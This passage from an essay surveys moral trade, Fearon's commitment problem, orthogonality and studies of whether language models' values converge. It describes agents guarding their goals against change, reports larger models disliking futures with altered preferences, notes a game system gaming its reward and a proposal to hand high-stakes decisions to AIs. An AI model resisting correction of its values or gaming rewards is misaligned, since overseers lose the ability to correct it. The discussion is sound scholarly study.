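The British Parliament made a bargain of this kind in 1833, when it abolished slavery in most of the empire and voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners. Some abolitionists objected that compensation treated the owners as if they had been entitled to own people. The enslaved people had no part in the bargain and received none of the money. Ord says that a moral trade is sure to be an improvement only by the standards of those who make it.

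### Trust and threats

Mathematicians can share a theorem without trusting each other, because anyone can check the proof. A moral trade usually needs two kinds of trust. One is what Ord calls factual trust, which means Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't eating meat when she isn't there. Friends can take each other's word, and strangers can show receipts or deposit money that they lose if they cheat. A deal that either side can end also gives both a reason to keep it going.

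The other kind is counterfactual. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and a receipt can't show that. Even Paul may not know whether he would have. We seldom worry about this when we buy vegetables, because we know the greengrocer wouldn't have given them to us for nothing.

Strict Kantians might have an advantage in making deals, because others can rely on them if they regard breaking a promise as always wrong. Ord points out that most consequentialists would have to break a deal whenever doing so led to a better outcome, for instance when nobody would find out. Consequentialists would therefore depend more on penalties and reputation.

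Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, because vegetarians would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. But withholding offers wouldn't stop someone from threatening to mistreat animals unless he is paid. People who care about animals would then be worse off whether they paid or refused, and he could demand more from those who cared more.

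### When power is about to shift

The political scientist James Fearon explained how people can fail to reach a bargain even when they understand each other accurately. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why states ever fight when they could divide whatever they are fighting over and avoid the losses of war. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that economists have a similar puzzle about strikes.

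Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year. The stronger state has an 80% chance of winning all of it in a war, and a war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year. The stronger state can expect 70 a year from fighting and the weaker one 10. Any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

Now suppose both know that in a year the weaker state will have grown enough to win a war with 70% probability. It will then expect 60 a year from a war, so it will never leave its rival more than 40. It would promise today to let its rival have 75 a year forever, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. Even if it gives up the whole 100 this year, its rival can expect at most 100 + 9 × 40 = 460 over ten years of peace, while fighting now is worth 700 to the rival. The declining state therefore attacks, although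 both would be better off if they could rely on the promise.

Fearon's other main explanation is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to the period before some state develops superintelligent AI, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because states can't make credible commitments.

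People with rival moral frameworks can have the same problem. Sixteenth-century Catholics who expected Protestants to outnumber them in a generation had a reason to act while Catholics were still the majority, whatever the Protestants promised. An overlapping consensus would solve the problem if everyone knew it existed, because a declining group has little to fear from rivals who would tolerate it on principle. But a group that intends to persecute others when it can has a strong reason to profess toleration while it is weak. So the moral reasons Rawls relies on must be sincere, and other people must be able to tell that they are.

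### *Convergence and Compromise*

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how much moral trade could achieve in a future with vast wealth and superintelligent AI. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, and they think most people are unlikely to come to agree on the correct moral view and act on it. If we reach a near-best future at all, they expect it to be because a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, holds the correct view, is willing to devote most of its resources to it, and trades with everyone else.

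Their main example is a division of territory. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they want, because the majority has little use for more than one galaxy.

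The two groups might even share the same resources. For example, people who think that only pleasure makes a life go well and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Each group might value this society almost as highly as one designed solely around its own values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less from trade between people whose views are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much. If two groups both want as many galaxies as possible, one can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two people who each want everything devoted to worshipping a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

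These hopes depend on several assumptions. People must be able to make unbreakable contracts, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI could make possible. Power must be spread widely enough for the correct view to have some supporters with resources to trade. The majority must not ban things that matter little to it but a lot to a minority. Timing may also matter, because people who are already very rich have satisfied their modest wants, and their remaining wants may be much harder to satisfy.

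MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, so carrying out threats with even a small share of the world's resources could destroy most of the future's value. If people can prevent such threats, they think trade could lead to a near-best future unless the correct moral view is linear in resources. If people can't, the prospects are good only on a few views, and some futures could be worse than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they haven't studied threats in much depth, and they aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

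These conclusions are judgments about a distant future, and no experiment or formal model supports them. They also depend heavily on the assumption about contracts. If nobody can break a promise, a growing power can promise not to exploit its strength later, and Fearon's commitment problem disappears. The essay shows how much people with different moral views might gain once they can rely on each other's promises, but it is less help with the harder problem of reaching that point.

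### What would make coexistence stable

Taken together, these arguments support five conditions under which rival moral frameworks could coexist stably:

- **People have a way to settle what to do when an act affects everyone.** Jonas's argument about coordination supports this, although separate jurisdictions or a vote can meet the need without a shared theory.
- **Whoever becomes stronger still has a reason to keep the agreement.** Rawls finds that reason in people's moral doctrines, and Basu finds it in institutions that make a takeover unprofitable.
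- **Neither side has to consent to something it regards as an atrocity.** Ord's examples show how much people can trade when this holds, and the two parties' dispute over the death penalty shows why they can't when it doesn't.
- **People can rely on promises about the future.** Ord's problem of trust and Fearon's commitment problem both support this, and it matters most when one side expects to decline.
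- **Threats don't pay.** MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument supports this most directly, since threats could wipe out everything that people gain from trade.

The last two conditions seem to require an authority strong enough to enforce promises and punish threats. But anyone who controlled that authority could use it to impose a single moral framework on everyone. Rivals might therefore fight over it, as Hilbert and Brouwer did over a journal.

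## Whether very capable minds would keep different moral frameworks

Some moral realists expect better reasoners to find the same moral truths and act on them. If they are right, greater intelligence could end the rivalry between moral frameworks without anyone enforcing a settlement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds instead that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any ultimate goal. As with classical and constructive mathematics, very capable minds might agree on what follows from each moral framework and still differ over which one to use.

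### The case for convergence

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out an argument for convergence by the mathematician Olle Häggström:

1. Some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This is moral realism.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is moral internalism.
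4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

In a 2020 survey, about 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so probably few accept both.

Dung's main reply is that internalism is only a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. An internalist can admit that an AI could write excellent ethics papers, say that killing is wrong, and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist would just add that the AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

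Peter Railton makes a more modest claim, that an AI might learn to respond to moral considerations while learning to respond to everything else. Dung answers that understanding morality is different from caring about it. This is an objection to the view that a superintelligence must be moral, but Railton was talking about what is likely, and the "responsiveness" he has in mind may include some motivation.

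The second premise also has support. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that since humans are reasonably competent in subjects where nobody can check the answers, we should expect AIs to become very competent in them. The pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposing that most high-stakes decisions go to well-tested AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments.

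In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead people to agree about morality. People now agree about the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want both favour curing diseases. With far more power over the future, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which nobody wants much, and the second might find that worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

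If reasoners agreed on the facts and made no logical mistakes but still disagreed about morality, that would be evidence against convergence. But a realist can always say they need to reflect for longer, so the prediction that they will converge is hard to test unless realists specify how much reflection is enough.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal", meaning that they can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph.

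Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with there being moral truths. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be a superb planner, and that a superintelligence might likewise lack whatever faculty one needs to grasp moral truths fully.

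Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Current AI offers some support. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to increase a numerical reward, and Dung notes that programmers can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game properly. Refuting the thesis would require showing that a system can acquire certain abilities only if it has certain goals. Dung leaves open whether the abilities of a superintelligence might depend on its goals in this way.

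The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it could hold even if all the minds people actually build turn out alike. But Bostrom also gives a reason for differences to last. An agent that wants to maximize happiness can foresee that it would produce less happiness if it became a Kantian, so it has a reason to prevent the change. An agent with almost any other final goal has a similar reason to protect that goal.

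### Switching logics and switching moralities

People who know both classical and constructive mathematics well don't all choose the same one. Bishop was a distinguished classical analyst before he rejected classical mathematics, and Weyl returned to classical mathematics while still agreeing with much of Brouwer's criticism of it. But mathematicians often choose by task. Brouwer used classical methods in topology, Brasca and Clemente avoided the axiom of choice because their infinitesimals required them to, and an AI prover can work with or without classical tactics. Two people who use different logics for different tasks needn't disagree about anything, so much of the variety in mathematics is weak evidence that moral disagreement would survive among capable minds.

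Coexistence in mathematics also depends on people agreeing about what follows from each system, which they can do by checking proofs. Moral principles are less exact. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models OpenAI's document on how its models should behave and asked whether particular responses complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often interpreted the same principle differently. More capable judges might agree more often, but if they didn't, capable minds would disagree even about what a framework requires.

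It isn't clear that anyone can switch moral frameworks as a mathematician switches logics. Suppose a doctor reasons as a utilitarian when she allocates vaccines and as a Kantian when she talks to patients. If she has a rule for when to use each, the rule and the two theories together make up a single framework, which tells her what to do in every case. The rule has to be precise, because sooner or later she could free a bed for someone sicker by lying to a patient. If she has no rule and picks whichever theory suits her, she can do anything that either theory permits, which is a much looser morality than either.

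A mathematician can choose a logic based on what she wants from a proof, such as an algorithm or a short argument, and these purposes come from outside the logic. But we are supposed to judge our purposes by a moral framework, so a person who picks one to suit her purposes has already decided what matters most. The mathematician also has no reason to stop herself from using a different logic tomorrow, whereas on Bostrom's account a committed utilitarian has a reason not to become a Kantian.

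One experiment comes close to testing a switch between moral frameworks. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote software after reading a statement of values. The researchers rewrote a statement about openness as rules, as outcomes to pursue and as virtues. Agents given any of the three versions scored higher on average than agents given no values, but the rules and outcomes versions each scored about 2% lower than the original. The rewritten statements were also longer, which may explain the difference. They kept the same commitments, so the agents' ethics changed more in form than in content.

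### Whether AI models' values are becoming more alike

Researchers can look for convergence directly in AI systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate a score, or utility, for every outcome, and compared these scores across models. The better two models did on a standard test of knowledge, the more similar their scores tended to be. More capable models also had more coherent preferences, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

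Later work supports the finding about coherence better than the finding about similarity. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and start work on them. The more capable models again had fewer cycles, at least when the tasks were questions to answer. The models ranked types of question similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). For tasks from different industries, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement. When the researchers let the models write about anything, 84% of the essays were contemplative. When they gave the models free time with a computer and web access, some drew fractals and another read astronomy news.

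Other researchers question whether these preferences amount to values:

- Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed in 58.6% of cases and its smaller sibling GPT-5.4-Mini in 74.3%. With it off, they passed in 41.3% and 54.1%. So reasoning helped but size didn't. The test is severe, since one small dip counts as a failure.
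- *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examines the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that a model valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When the model could give a neutral answer, its scores for the countries became much more uniform.
- Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, could predict 94% of seven newer models' choices from fitted utilities. But as Wang and colleagues report, using those preferences as rewards had no reliable effect on how well the models worked.

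The most striking evidence of similarity between models comes from Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses that expressed ten values, such as security or benevolence. They then counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, while the correlation between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

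This is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison reduces each model to ten averages, so two models could match perfectly while choosing security in entirely different dilemmas. The people also answered only about 110 questions each, while most models answered 15,000. If someone picks a value 10% of the time, chance will typically shift the measured share by about 3 percentage points in 110 answers, but by only a quarter of a point in 15,000. Some of the variety among the people is therefore noise. The people's average also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average, as we would expect if the models had learned a sort of average from human writing.

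Models differ more when they must trade one value off against another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote over 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other, and gave them to 12 models. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 cases, and most models diverged in over 70,000. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these numbers don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

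*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) also found differences between companies' models, in their ratings of how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes. For almost every company, the larger models were further from the average American than the smaller ones, giving more weight to care and fairness and less to loyalty and authority. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with some 95,000 people who had answered an international survey. The advanced models formed a tight cluster outside the human range, which the researchers attributed to how companies train them.

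The models seem to share broad priorities but not a way of settling hard cases. People, too, often share principles, such as those of the Belmont Report, without agreeing on how to settle hard cases.

### How shared data can produce agreement

A moral realist might take the growing similarity as a sign that better reasoners are approaching the truth. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, and a simple calculation shows how that could work. Suppose each model's score for an outcome is the sum of a tendency it picked up from the shared data and an error of its own. If the shared part has variance 1 across outcomes and the independent errors have variance e, the correlation between two models is

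1/(1 + e).

The correlation is 0.5 for weak models with e = 1 and 0.9 for strong models, which learn from the data more accurately and have e = 1/9. The strong models are more alike because they make fewer errors in learning the same tendency, whether or not that tendency is morally correct.

Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that when models rated teaching from classroom transcripts, their ratings matched one another's much better than they matched those of human experts. Companies often train models to score well on a single measure of what people prefer, and *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that this makes their answers more uniform. This training isn't the only cause, since *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that models asked for metaphors tended to settle on the same ones even before it. Some of the similarity is also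 an artefact of the comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated ones, though it found some extra similarity beyond this.

We should also be careful about claims that better reasoners favour one framework. In 2025 researchers reported that an OpenAI model trained to reason gave more utilitarian answers than the ordinary model GPT-4o to trolley problems, in which sacrificing one person can save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test with better wording, and GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 99–100% of the time, just like the reasoning models. The language of the question can also matter. According to *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the moral values that predicted models' judgments were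 much the same in English, Russian and Chinese but different in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish.

Models trained on the writings of separate traditions, and for different purposes, would provide better evidence for moral truth if they reached a conclusion that none of those writings favoured. None of these experiments tested for that.

### Building several sets of values into AI

Some researchers don't want AI systems to converge. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training models on people's average preferences erases legitimate differences between them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns against a "Silicon Valley default". The alternative is pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people with different values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out the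 programme in 2024 and distinguished three forms, which *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) summarises:

- **Overton.** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
- **Steerable.** The model adopts whatever perspective the user asks for.
- **Distributional.** The model's answers vary as a population's do. If 60% of people would say yes, it says yes 60% of the time.

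All three are hard to achieve. One early method used a separate model to represent each community and then combined the models' answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each model really represents its community, which is difficult to test, and uses data on people's actual values instead. Steering is imperfect too. Huang and colleagues found that models were good at picking the response that expressed a given value, but did up to 6.6% worse when told to answer as a person who held that value.

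Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would suit an adviser better than an agent. Suppose an AI has to decide whether to tell a lie that will prevent two other lies. An Overton model can explain both sides, but it still has to either lie or not. A steerable model does what its user wants, which leaves the conflict to its users. A distributional model might lie in 60% of such cases, a policy that neither Kantians nor utilitarians would recommend. Bentham's Bulldog's objection to locking in current values also applies to a model that copies today's opinions and never updates them.

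Newer methods are meant to combine many views into one decision. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists one based on group decision-making. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of US citizens, which reduced its political bias. Both approaches produce an answer an agent can act on, but somebody has to choose who belongs to the group and how much each member counts.

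Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, start by asking "How can we live together?" rather than which values are correct. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which the patches are communities with their own norms and the stitches are the means by which people learn those norms, adapt them and settle conflicts. They reply to the charge of relativism that every society needs these means to be sound, whatever its communities' norms, and that we can study rigorously which ways of handling conflict work.

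This doesn't fully answer the charge. A society can be peaceful because the people it oppresses are too weak to resist, and anyone who puts stability first will find it hard to say what is wrong with that. Mary, who thinks every execution is murder by the state, would not be reassured that executions cause little conflict. But Leibo and colleagues need people to agree only about how to handle disagreement, not about morality, and people with different frameworks have agreed on that before.

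### How capability affects stability

Greater capability could make such agreements easier to keep. Bostrom describes an agent that misses out on good deals because others don't trust it. If it can rewrite its own goals, it can make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. This would solve the trust problem that limits moral trade. A utilitarian AI that did this would no longer break a promise just because doing so led to a better outcome, so it would have become slightly Kantian in order to cooperate.

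A simple program can check a proof by a far more capable prover, as Lean did with Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has a comparable way to check an AI's goals, and a more capable AI may be better at hiding them.

Capable agents might also lack a source of stability that people have. Rawls hoped that people who first accepted toleration out of prudence would come to value it for its own sake. Agents that guard their goals as Bostrom expects wouldn't change this way. The choices Mazeika and colleagues recorded are faint evidence of such guarding. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed, although the researchers stress that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

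Power also weakens the pressure to get along with others. Forethought's essay describes how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, when its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A group that no longer needed anyone else's cooperation would face no such pressure. It might also forbid what others value most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of rich countries that ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which may be among the best things money can buy if only pleasure matters.

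The gap in capability between the parties probably matters most for stability, more than how capable they all are. If everyone becomes better at planning and at checking promises, no one is necessarily more likely to win a conflict than before. But if one group becomes far more capable than the others, it has less reason to compromise.

Suppose two groups are equally likely to pull ahead, and the winner could take everything. Each values having everything at 10 and having nothing at 0, so competing is worth an average of 5 to each. A fair division is worth 8 to each, because their aims differ enough for both to get most of what they want. Both therefore do better by committing to the division before they know who will win. They need a way to make that commitment binding, because a group that is clearly ahead can get 10 by refusing to divide.
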